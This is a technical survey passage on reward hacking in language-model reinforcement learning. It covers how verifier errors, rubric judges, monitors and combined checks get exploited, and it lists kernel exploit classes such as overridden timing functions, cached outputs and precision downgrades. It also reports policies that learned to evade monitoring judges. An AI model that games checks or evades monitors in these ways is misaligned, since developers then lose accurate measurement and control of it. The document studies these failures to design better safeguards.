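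Kernel rewards that grow with speed would remove this protection. Suppose seven of eight kernels are correct and run as fast as the reference, so each gets a reward of 1, while the eighth is the ReLU exploit, which gets 374. The group mean is about 48, and after normalisation the correct kernels each have an advantage of −0.35 and the exploit has one of 2.5, the same values as for seven failures and one success. Capping the speed reward would shrink the gap between the rewards, but a single outlier would still have the same normalised advantage if the other seven rewards were equal.

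### Fixing one exploit at a time

Exposure, meaning how often the policy produces an exploit and the judge accepts it, predicts which exploit takes hold first, but another may replace it. An update makes an attempt more likely when its reward is above the group mean. That mean is low at the start, and the exploit with the highest exposure spreads fastest. Once that exploit makes up most of the group, the mean approaches its acceptance rate. If the judge accepts it 61% of the time, a second exploit that passes 90% of the time will still become more common on average, provided that the policy still produces it.

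In three of four runs where the team had planted a common exploit and a rarer one with a higher false-accept rate, the rarer exploit had replaced the common one by the end of the run. It took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps after the common one. In the fourth run, the policy had stopped producing the rarer exploit, and the common one remained dominant.

Lyu and colleagues also simulated repairing the judge by adding a rule that rejected one exploit. In two runs, blocking the exploit with the highest false-accept rate did not change which exploit won. In two other runs, blocking the previous winner delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps before a different exploit took over. A developer who repairs a judge therefore has to recalculate exposure for all the remaining exploits.

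### Random noise and systematic errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) argue for tolerating errors in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and corrupted the test results. In their main experiment, they reversed all the results in a group with probability *p* (the noise rate), making a new random choice each time. The trained policy's reward stayed within one percentage point of the clean runs at noise rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, but fell substantially at 40%. These estimates are uncertain. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse than the clean runs to 1.8 points better.

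Reversing a group's rewards turns each advantage *A* into −*A*, so the average advantage is

(1 − *p*)·*A* + *p*·(−*A*) = (1 − 2*p*)·*A*.

At 20% noise this is 0.6*A*. On average, the update is weaker but still points in the right direction. The errors also don't depend on what the policy writes, so the policy can't learn to exploit them.

Plesner and colleagues state that these experiments do not model persistent blind spots. They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. The best reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for real tests. Each judge was tested in only one run, and the two differed in more than their error rates, but the weaker judge clearly did more harm than 20% random noise.

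In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied verifier errors that depend on the answer. They trained models to add and subtract decimals, using a verifier that made one chosen kind of mistake.

False rejects mostly delayed learning. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at first included nearly all the correct ones. Qwen, one of the two policies, switched to Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

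One verifier accepted any answer within a set relative error of the correct one, much like a numerical test with a loose tolerance. By about step 50, the policy had learned to give answers within that range, so the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer. These false accepts meant that all attempts received the same reward, so their advantages fell to zero and learning stopped well short of the level an exact verifier would have allowed.

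Another verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular keyword, and the damage depended on the keyword. One keyword was a polite opening that the policy could put before sound reasoning, so training only plateaued. The other was associated with programming, and the policy began writing code and inventing the code's output, so its accuracy fell to almost zero. Egashira and colleagues traced the difference to whether attempts with the keyword tended to be better or worse than average by the true standard. They also found that a harmful keyword had little effect if the policy rarely used it at the start, which fits the role of *p* in exposure.

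The verifier's error rate before training was a poor predictor of how well training would go. When the team halved the accepted range so that it covered only values on one side of the right answer, the verifier made fewer false accepts at first, but training went worse. They suggest that the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently. A developer who tightens a tolerance should therefore also check whether the remaining errors all fall on the same side of the right answer.

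Using an exact verifier at one step in ten largely prevented the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it at half the steps. The policy usually kept triggering the false accepts but learned to combine them with correct work. This is encouraging for checks that are too resource-intensive to run on every attempt, such as LARK's proofs, although nobody has tried the method on kernels.

The claim that noisy verifiers are tolerable therefore holds for errors unrelated to the policy's behaviour. Kernel checkers mostly make errors that are related to it. For example, a test with only positive inputs will accept the same faulty ReLU kernel every time. So the 20% figure should not serve as an error budget for a gate.

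### Leaky test suites

Systematic false accepts do not always lead to visible harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran an experiment with a preregistered main analysis on a set of Python training problems. One group of runs received reward for passing the original tests, which average about three per problem and accept some wrong programs. The other group had to pass a separate suite of about 105 tests per problem. Both groups used the same model, problems, random seeds and amount of training.

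After 400 steps, the policies trained on the stricter tests were only 0.20 percentage points better on new problems (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). This rules out a loss of 1.5 points, the limit Zhang had set for a harmless leak. But the leak did inflate the training reward by 8.37 points.

An audit that took little compute predicted which problems would produce false accepts. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured how many of the programs that passed the original tests failed stricter ones. That fraction had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were false accepts during training. On problems the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false accepts, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

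Not all of these programs were wrong, since the stricter tests have faults too. Zhang examined all 2,821 false accepts from the main model and confirmed that 47.6% were faulty, with a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. The others failed for reasons such as invalid test inputs, time limits or stricter tests that rejected correct code. The confirmed shares for two other small models were 45.4% and 62.8%.

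The share of false accepts did not grow during training, and the untrained models were already making the same mistakes. On the problem where false accepts were most persistent, all 55 faulty programs were different. Zhang concludes that the tests selected existing mistakes and did not teach the policy to exploit the tests.

The contrast with the arithmetic experiments probably depends on whether one behaviour works on many tasks. Every group reinforces a keyword that passes everywhere, but a mistake in one programming problem is reinforced only when that problem comes up. Kernel exploits can be either type. A misplaced index in hinge loss helps with one task, while skipping work for the benchmark's exact shape could help with many. Zhang's policies also had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger policies or longer runs might produce a general exploit that these did not.

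### Optimistic and pessimistic verifiers

To measure how much harm a flawed verifier does, researchers need the true reward for every attempt, which is rarely available. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) created a task where a program can calculate that reward. The model receives a request described by ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. It must state whether a set of access rules allows or blocks the request, and name the features responsible. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can find every minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of features that determines the decision and includes no unnecessary ones.

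The exact reward grades the explanation as well as the decision, which makes it a process reward. It is

*r\** = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) − penalties,

where *P* is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and *R* is the share of the best-matching minimal reason that the explanation cites. The penalties are for excessive length and wrong decisions. Suppose three features settle a decision and the model cites those three plus five others. Then *P* = 3/8, *R* = 1 and *r\** is about 0.55, whereas citing only the right three would give 1.

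The team built seven degraded verifiers, each with one flaw, and measured them before training. Selection error is the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. A verifier is optimistic if its scores are too high on average and pessimistic if they are too low.

Training began from a model with a true reward of 0.731. Where the last column has two figures, they come from two runs.

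| Verifier | Flaw | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (control) | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Rewards any set of features that settles the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Has no penalty for irrelevant features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Extraction noise | Misreads each feature with probability 15% | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
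| Coarse taxonomy | Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the access rules | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Uses a model to read which features the explanation cites | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The judge's selection error comes from a different set of test cases, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

Training produced four outcomes. The first was padding, which occurred under the two optimistic verifiers that don't penalise irrelevant features. In one configuration, the sufficiency verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to cite more features, because a long enough list always contains a sufficient reason. Its explanations did not use more words, so a word limit would not have caught the padding.

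The outcome-only verifier led to saturation. The model nearly always made the right decision, so almost every attempt received full reward, and 137 of the 150 training steps had no differences from which to learn. Extraction noise diluted the signal instead. The true reward still rose to 0.821 when the verifier misread 5% of features but fell to 0.641 at 30%. A rate of 15% may sound like the noise that Plesner and colleagues found tolerable, but with ten features to misread it corrupts

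1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%

of explanations.

The last three verifiers in the table did little or no harm. Their scores were sometimes wrong, but they usually ranked explanations correctly, and GRPO-style training depends mainly on the ranking within a group.

Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected the model to exploit the judge, Claude Haiku, because its early scores were too high. The audit gave a better forecast, since the judge's selection error was fairly low and its scores were slightly pessimistic on the audit's test cases. But this was a single run, and the judge only identified the cited features, from which ordinary code calculated the reward. The result is therefore stronger support for using a language model to extract facts, as FormalJudge does, than for using one to assess overall quality.

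Across the original runs, damage was roughly proportional to selection error multiplied by the share of steps that produced an update. For the same value of that product, optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. An optimistic verifier rewards bad attempts, which the policy can learn to exploit, whereas a pessimistic one mostly rejects good attempts. The team fitted this relation after the original runs finished, so those runs cannot test it.

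The team repeated the experiment with different software, another model and several other settings, with mixed results. The verifier lowered the true reward in all ten replications of the sufficiency run, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage than pessimistic ones, but the ratio of the damage, 3.2, has an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The size of the damage did not replicate. It was 0.218 in the original runs and 0.017 to 0.096 in the replications. The team tested several explanations for this gap, including numerical precision and the number of trained parameters, but none accounted for it.

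Arunkumar and colleagues recommend a pessimistic verifier when some bias is unavoidable. The arithmetic experiments support this, since false rejects mostly caused delay. For kernels, though, a pessimistic gate can steer the policy towards slower code, as LARK's refusals can.

### Rubrics

Many tasks have no exact reward, so developers give a judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and reward the policy for each criterion the judge marks as met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different developers graded the same answers as a reference, but their grades were not used in training.

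Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three reference judges reject / weight of all new credits.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

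Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. The two measures have different denominators, but the comparison shows that the earlier figure was a poor guide to what the policy would learn. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the other policy kept improving.

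Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the specific point. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

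A stronger judge cannot make up for a poor rubric. After training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, judges using the rubric preferred the new model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's. The answers had become more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. The specification was at fault, as in the KernelBench tasks whose reference always returns zero.

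Developers can watch for rubric exploitation during a run by comparing the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes doing this every 20 steps on questions outside the training set. It treats a widening gap between the scores as the warning sign, because a constant bias in either judge cannot make the gap widen. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that gives the judge a known bias, so that researchers can study how the bias leads to exploitation.

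Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a measure that needs no second judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then calculate how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood stopped rising within 100 steps of the peak in the reference judges' scores, while the weak judge's scores kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

### Penalising or dropping flagged attempts

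A developer can also keep the original checker and add a monitor, a second checker that looks only for exploitation. If the monitor flags an attempt, the developer can subtract a penalty from its reward or use what Wong and colleagues call screening, which drops the attempt from the update. A penalty pushes the policy away from flagged behaviour, while screening only stops the update from reinforcing it.

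Whether a penalty works depends first on arithmetic. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, code that compiles earns 0.5, passing the tests earns another 3, and the standard penalty is 3. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, and 35% of honest attempts succeed. The expected rewards are

exploit: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

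Honest work earns a higher reward. But if a weaker monitor catches only 67% of exploits and wrongly flags 3.5% of honest attempts, an exploit earns about 1.49 and an honest attempt about 1.45. Exploitation would then earn slightly more even if the monitor never got any worse.

In the experiments, simple penalties from either a judge or a probe (a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity) gave limited protection, and most runs still ended in exploitation. The experiments also included simulated monitors, made by randomly flipping 10% or 30% of the true labels. These did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. The same contrast between random and systematic errors appears in the work on verifiers. Policies can come to evade monitors that were highly accurate before training.

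The size of the penalty involves a trade-off. Small or infrequent penalties did not stop exploitation at all. Larger ones suppressed it better, but when the penalty was twice the reward for correct code and rose with the monitor's score, the policy degenerated in 40% of runs until it produced only wrong answers. Wong and colleagues recommend screening when the monitor is a probe, because it makes the monitor a smaller part of what the policy optimises, but screening brought no benefit with judges.

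Four judges that performed similarly before training gave different results when used as monitors. The policy trained with GLM 5.1 as its monitor solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for the policy trained with Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally did better, but reasoning before answering helped Qwen3 235B and hurt GLM 5.1.

The team then applied these lessons to their other two tasks, using easier problems, monitors that flagged more work, and either a more capable judge or a probe with screening. On medical questions, the policy agreed with a patient's wrong guess 22 to 23 percentage points less often, matching a policy trained without the faulty reward. On biographies, the more capable judge reduced invented facts to a similar baseline, but the probe lowered exploitation by only 9 points. The probe had caught 68% of the exploits in its own training data but only about 30%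 of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

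## The arithmetic of combining checks

A second checker can catch exploits that the first one misses. How much it helps depends on how the developer combines the two verdicts and on whether the checkers miss the same exploits.

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of exploits and reject 3% of honest work, and their errors are independent. If work must pass both, an exploit gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Honest work also has to pass both, so the pair rejects 1 − 0.97² ≈ 5.9% of it. If work needs to pass only one, 19% of exploits get through and the pair rejects 0.09% of honest work.

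A majority vote among three such checkers would improve both rates, to 2.8% and 0.3%. Voting makes sense for several judges that answer the same question, but it doesn't suit a gate that mixes proofs, tests and judges. If an exact checker finds an input on which a kernel gives the wrong output, two favourable verdicts from other checkers should not overrule it.

### Rules for combining verdicts

| Rule | False accepts | False rejects |
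|---|---|---|
| Every check must pass | Fall to the exploits that all the checks miss | Rise, because each check adds its own |
| Any check may flag work for human review | Fall, except for flagged exploits that the reviewer clears | Fall to the reviewer's own mistakes, but review takes time |
| Cheap checks run first, and costly ones see only what survives | Match "every check must pass" if all survivors go on, and are higher if only a sample does | Match "every check must pass" if all survivors go on, and are lower if only a sample does |
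| One check settles another's refusals | Include exploits that the first check refuses and the second accepts | Fall, because a refusal no longer counts as a failure |

Running the cheap checks first saves money. If a judge's verdict costs one cent, judging a million attempts costs $10,000. A numerical test that first rejects 70% of the attempts reduces that to $3,000. At $73 each, LARK proofs for the other 300,000 could still cost $21.9 million, so the developer can afford them only for a sample.

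The effect of auditing depends on which attempts are sampled. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), a strong verifier rechecked some of the attempts that had passed a weak one during GRPO training on coding problems. When the audits went first to groups in which few attempts had passed, exploitation fell almost to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Auditing groups in random order left it at 36% to 52% late in training and used the strong verifier about twice as often. An accepted exploit has its largest advantage in a group where few other attempts pass, so catching it there removes the most reinforcement.

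Auditing the low-pass groups worked no better than auditing random ones unless a caught exploit received a lower reward than a failed attempt. If the two rewards are equal, every attempt in a group whose only passes were exploits gets the same reward, so the group produces no update. A lower reward makes the exploit less likely than an honest failure.

Using one check to decide the cases another leaves undecided carries a different risk, because the policy can learn to write exploits that the first check never decides. Suppose an exact checker never accepts an exploit but leaves 20% of them undecided, and those go to a judge that misses 10% of exploits. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of exploits. If the exact checker leaves every exploit undecided, the miss rate rises to 10%, the same as with the judge alone.

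The second check should rule only on answers that the first check declines to judge, not on answers it rejects. The hybrid verifier that Huang and colleagues tested on mathematics sent every rejected answer to a language model, which allowed empty answers to earn a reward.

### When two checks miss the same exploit

The 1% figure above assumes that the two checks' misses are unrelated. To drop that assumption, let *X*₁ be 1 if the first check misses an exploit and 0 if it catches it, and let *m*₁ be its miss rate. Define *X*₂ and *m*₂ in the same way for the second check. The covariance of *X*₁ and *X*₂ is the chance that both miss, minus *m*₁*m*₂. Their correlation *ρ* is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)) and √(*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)). Rearranging gives

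P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

If two checks each miss 10% of exploits and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, both checks miss 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7% of exploits. The second check therefore misses 37% of the exploits that got past the first, compared with 10% of exploits overall.

The same correlation does more damage, relative to independence, when the checks are accurate:

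| Miss rate of each check | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, at a correlation of 0.3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3.7% | 3.7 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.31% | 31 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 301 |

Even at a correlation of 0.3 between two checks' misses, the less accurate check can add no detections. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use the formula above for pairs of language models in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* and note that the chance of a joint miss can never exceed the smaller of the two miss rates. If one check misses 10% of exploits and the other 1%, that limit is 1%, and the formula reaches it at a correlation of about 0.30. The first check then misses every exploit that the second one misses.

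### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

The best-known evidence against assuming independence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a vote among the outputs hides individual faults. In Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and did not discuss the program with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment.

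Knight and Leveson then ran a million random tests and compared every version's output with that of a trusted reference program. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates.

Some pairs overlapped far more than that. One student's program at the University of Virginia failed 323 tests. A program from the University of California, Irvine, failed 936, including all 323 of those. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one.

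Four of the 27 programmers mistakenly compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results after rounding. Knight and Leveson blame such faults on gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not on the specification. They also suggest that ordinary testing may remove the faults unique to one program and leave the common ones. A gate that first runs the checks that take little compute could similarly leave the later checks with exploits that are hard for every check to detect.

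The experiment used one fairly small program, and Knight and Leveson warned against generalising from it or concluding that N-version programming never works. Some supporters of the method criticised the study anyway, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Five agent systems wrote 48 programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

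Correlation reduced the benefit of voting across several programs, but much of it remained. A single program failed 387 tests on average, while a majority vote of three failed 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed.

### Correlated errors between language models

Judges have even more in common than programmers from two universities, since their developers train them on similar text by similar methods. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open-weight models whether claims from five datasets were true. They adjusted the models' thresholds for answering "yes", because models that answer yes too readily accept many of the same false claims even if their errors are independent. After this adjustment, two models both accepted a false claim 13.3% of the time. Independent errors would have produced a rate of 9.3%, so correlation added 4.0 percentage points.

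Using probes of models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing models from different families barely helped. With one type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but joint misses fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, joint misses rose slightly. The probes made many errors, so much of the overlap would be expected by chance. For two checks that each miss 1% of exploits, a correlation of 0.3 would account for 97% of joint misses, so diversity could matter far more when the checks are accurate.

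Model family also doesn't reliably predict which models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models in the study had more strongly correlated errors, so upgrading both judges in a pair may make their mistakes more similar.

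Larger panels add less than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / 4.13 ≈ 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. Some of those items are ambiguous, because the correct label was a majority vote of 100 people who often disagreed, so the figures probably overstate the overlap on clearer tasks.

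Pairwise correlations don't determine how often three or more checks all miss the same exploit. Suppose checks A and B each miss half of all exploits, independently. If check C misses an exploit when exactly one of A and B misses it, and catches it otherwise, no exploit gets past all three. If C instead misses when A and B both miss or both catch, a quarter of exploits get past all three. Every pairwise correlation is zero in both cases.

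Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found this kind of gap. All 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. A developer with three checks should therefore measure how often all three miss the same exploit, because pairwise correlations may underestimate that rate.

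### Choosing checks that fail for different reasons

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, explain when a second check is worth adding. Some faults are harder to find than others, and the difficulty depends on the method. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of exploit. A judge misses 2% of the first kind and 18% of the second, while a numerical test misses 18% of the first and 2% of the second. Each check misses 10% overall. If misses are independent within each kind, the joint miss rates are

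two such judges: ½(0.02² + 0.18²) = 1.64%

judge and test: ½(0.02 × 0.18 + 0.18 × 0.02) = 0.36%.

Two judges together miss more than the 1% of exploits they would miss if their errors were independent overall, because an exploit that escapes one is probably of a kind that judges find hard. The judge and the test together miss fewer than 1%, because each is strong where the other is weak. Littlewood and colleagues prove that repeating one method can never do better than independence predicts. Two different methods do worse than independence predicts only if the same faults tend to be hard for both.

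For kernels, this favours combining a proof with a numerical test, since the proof covers untested inputs and the test covers rounding. But a gate can offer less protection than its number of checks suggests. A proof and a numerical test both pass a correct kernel that tampers with the timer, as the earlier table of blind spots indicates, so a gate with all three kinds of check relies on the judge alone to catch that exploit.

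### Honest work that fails the gate

Three independent checks that each reject 3% of honest work together reject 1 − 0.97³ ≈ 8.7% of it. Overlap helps here, because the total stays at 3% if all three reject the same honest work.

Refusals can make honest work fail much more often. If one of the three checks is an exact checker that refuses 20% of honest kernels because it cannot handle them, and the gate counts a refusal as a failure, honest work fails 1 − 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.8 ≈ 25% of the time. The gate should therefore record refusals separately, so that the developer can send refused work to another check or leave it out of the training update. A sudden rise in refusals during training could also be a sign that the policy is learning to avoid the exact checker.

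When exploits are rare, most of a gate's flags can be false alarms even if the gate is accurate. Suppose 1% of 10,000 attempts are exploits, and the gate catches 95% of exploits but wrongly flags 5% of honest work:

exploits flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95

honest attempts flagged: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495.

Only 95 of the 590 flags, or 16%, are correct. If half the attempts were exploits, 95% of the same gate's flags would be correct. A gate that works well early in a run can therefore start to penalise honest work more often than exploits once exploits become rare.

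A second, independent check with the same error rates could screen the 590 flagged attempts before people review them. It would flag about 90 exploits and 25 honest attempts, so 78% of the remaining flags would be correct. However, it would miss about five exploits that the first check caught.

These calculations hold the gate's error rates fixed as exploits become rarer, but a judge's error rates may change. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) notes that the ratio of honest to exploitative sessions substantially affected judges in the benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues. Error rates measured on a test set where half the sessions are exploits may not apply to a training run where 1% are.

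### Exposure under several gates

Exposure, the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step, can be extended to several gates. An exploit then earns a reward only if all of them accept it, so

exposure = *N* × *p* × P(every gate accepts the exploit),

where *N* is again the number of attempts per step and *p* the exploit's share of them. If the gates' verdicts on that exploit are independent, the last factor is the product of their acceptance rates, *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₖ. This extension is a derivation from the formula of Lyu and colleagues, whose single-judge experiments did not test it.

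Take 256 attempts per step, a numerical test and a judge, with invented rates for two exploits:

| | Exploit A | Exploit B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts | 4% | 1% |
| Accepted by the test | 90% | 90% |
| Accepted by the judge | 5% | 90% |
| Exposure with the test alone | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| Exposure with both gates | 0.46 | 2.1 |

Adding the judge cuts A's exposure by a factor of 20 but B's by only 10%, so B becomes the more likely exploit. At these starting rates, B would be rewarded about 620 times in 300 steps, which is within the range at which exploits took hold in Lyu and colleagues' main runs. A would be rewarded about 140 times, which is below that range.

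If the two gates tend to accept an exploit on the same tasks, the product of their acceptance rates underestimates the chance that both accept it. That chance still cannot exceed the lowest acceptance rate. For exploit B the difference is small, since the product is 81% and the limit is 90%. For three gates that each accept an exploit 10% of the time, the product is 0.1% and the limit is 10%, which is 100 times higher. A developer who doesn't know how the verdicts are related can use the lowest acceptance rate as the worst case.

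### Optimisation towards the shared blind spot

Before training, exploits A and B together make up 5% of attempts, and both gates accept about 20% of them:

(0.04 × 0.045 + 0.01 × 0.81) / 0.05 ≈ 0.20.

An attempt that uses B earns a reward 81% of the time, compared with 4.5% for A, so training favours B. If B replaces A, the gates will accept 81% of exploits, four times the share measured before training.

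Adding gates lowers the initial miss rate but doesn't stop this shift, because the exploits that still earn rewards are the ones that every gate accepts. The correlation between the gates' misses, measured on the original mix, can become outdated for the same reason.

Wong and colleagues found evidence that policies can learn to evade judges they never trained against. They took responses from three training runs that used Qwen3 235B as the monitor and had three other judges assess them. Qwen's accuracy fell by 43%, and the other judges' accuracy fell by 30% to 34%. These estimates are imprecise (the interval for GLM 5.1, one of the other judges, runs from 12% to 48%), and Wong and colleagues note that stronger judges or better prompts might have reduced the drop. Still, a developer who replaces an exploited judge with a similar one may find that the new judge misses many of the same exploits.

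### Keeping one check out of the reward

The training record alone cannot reveal the exploits that a gate accepts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* by comparing two cases with the same policy and verifier. In one case every accepted answer is correct, and in the other some are wrong. The verifier gives identical rewards in both, so the records of answers, rewards and updates look the same, and no monitor that relies only on those records can distinguish the cases. For the same reason, no method that uses only the records can guarantee fewer accepted errors without the risk of rejecting correct answers.

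The proof assumes that no other information about correctness is available. Audits supply that information by checking whether some of the accepted answers are correct. In experiments that included a language model, Moya and colleagues used a partial audit to correct the training updates, which reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

A developer can also leave a check out of the reward and use it only to measure the policy, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their three reference judges. When they repeated the medical experiment with the weaker training judge on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the reference judges detected a similar rise in exploitation.

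The audit check can be expensive because it can run on a small sample. If 1% of accepted attempts are exploits, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. LARK proofs for all 300 would cost about $22,000, but a proof would reveal only the exploits that compute the wrong function.

Wong and colleagues' results suggest that the audit check should be of a different kind from those in the reward, since a second judge may miss the same exploits as the first. The audit also has to stay separate from the optimisation process. If the developer keeps adjusting the reward or choosing between models until the audit result looks good, the audit becomes another target for optimisation, even though the policy never receives its score.

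## Layered pipelines in use

Several teams already run different kinds of check one after another. The most detailed counts come from NVIDIA's *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 235 kernel problems extracted from the code of 124 AI models. The team had AI agents write fast solutions to the problems, and its checks rejected 589 of roughly 4,060 submissions (14.5%) as reward exploitation.

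### The order of checks in SOL-ExecBench

Each submission goes through up to five stages:

1. A language-model judge reads the source code before anything runs. It looks for exploits that are hard to detect at run time, such as disguised caching or unauthorised access to files.
2. The harness compiles and runs the submission in a separate process, so that one submission can't affect the scoring of the next.
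3. The harness compares the outputs with the reference's on several random inputs. It also checks their shape and number type, and rejects an all-zero output if the reference's output isn't zero.
4. The harness times the kernel. Before every timed run it clears the processor's cache and makes fresh copies of the inputs. It also watches for extra threads and for changes to the timing functions.
5. A person reviews any kernel that the team wants to adopt as a new baseline.

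The team set the tolerances by running the reference repeatedly on random inputs and adding a 25% margin to the absolute tolerance those runs needed. Before release, they also ran an optimising agent on every candidate problem and dropped those where the agent could get a high speedup by exploiting an ambiguity in the task. This filtering guards against faulty tasks like the KernelBench problems whose reference always returns zero.

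### Why the outputs match

Four classes of exploit account for 560 of the 589 rejections, if each submission counts only once.

| Class | Submissions | Why an output comparison passes it | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision downgrade | 259 (6.4%) | The extra rounding error is within the tolerance | Tighter tolerances |
| Overridden timing functions | 134 (3.3%) | The answer is correct and only the reported time is false | A check that the functions are unchanged |
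| Work on unrecorded streams | 100 (2.5%) | The work finishes, but the timer doesn't measure it | A ban on extra streams |
| Reused cached output | 67 (1.6%) | The stored answer is correct for the repeated input | Fresh copies of inputs at new memory addresses |

In a precision downgrade, the kernel does a 32-bit task in 16-bit arithmetic and converts the result back to 32 bits, so the output has the right type. One rounding to the standard 16-bit format changes a typical number by at most about 0.05%, a twentieth of a 1% tolerance. Lin and colleagues allow lower precision if the input and output types match and the result meets a tight tolerance. Whether a downgrade counts as an exploit or a legitimate optimisation therefore depends partly on the tolerance, so downgrades are the most likely source of false rejects.

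A submission can override the timing functions because it runs in the same process as the timer. The kernel may be correct, so better test inputs would not detect this.

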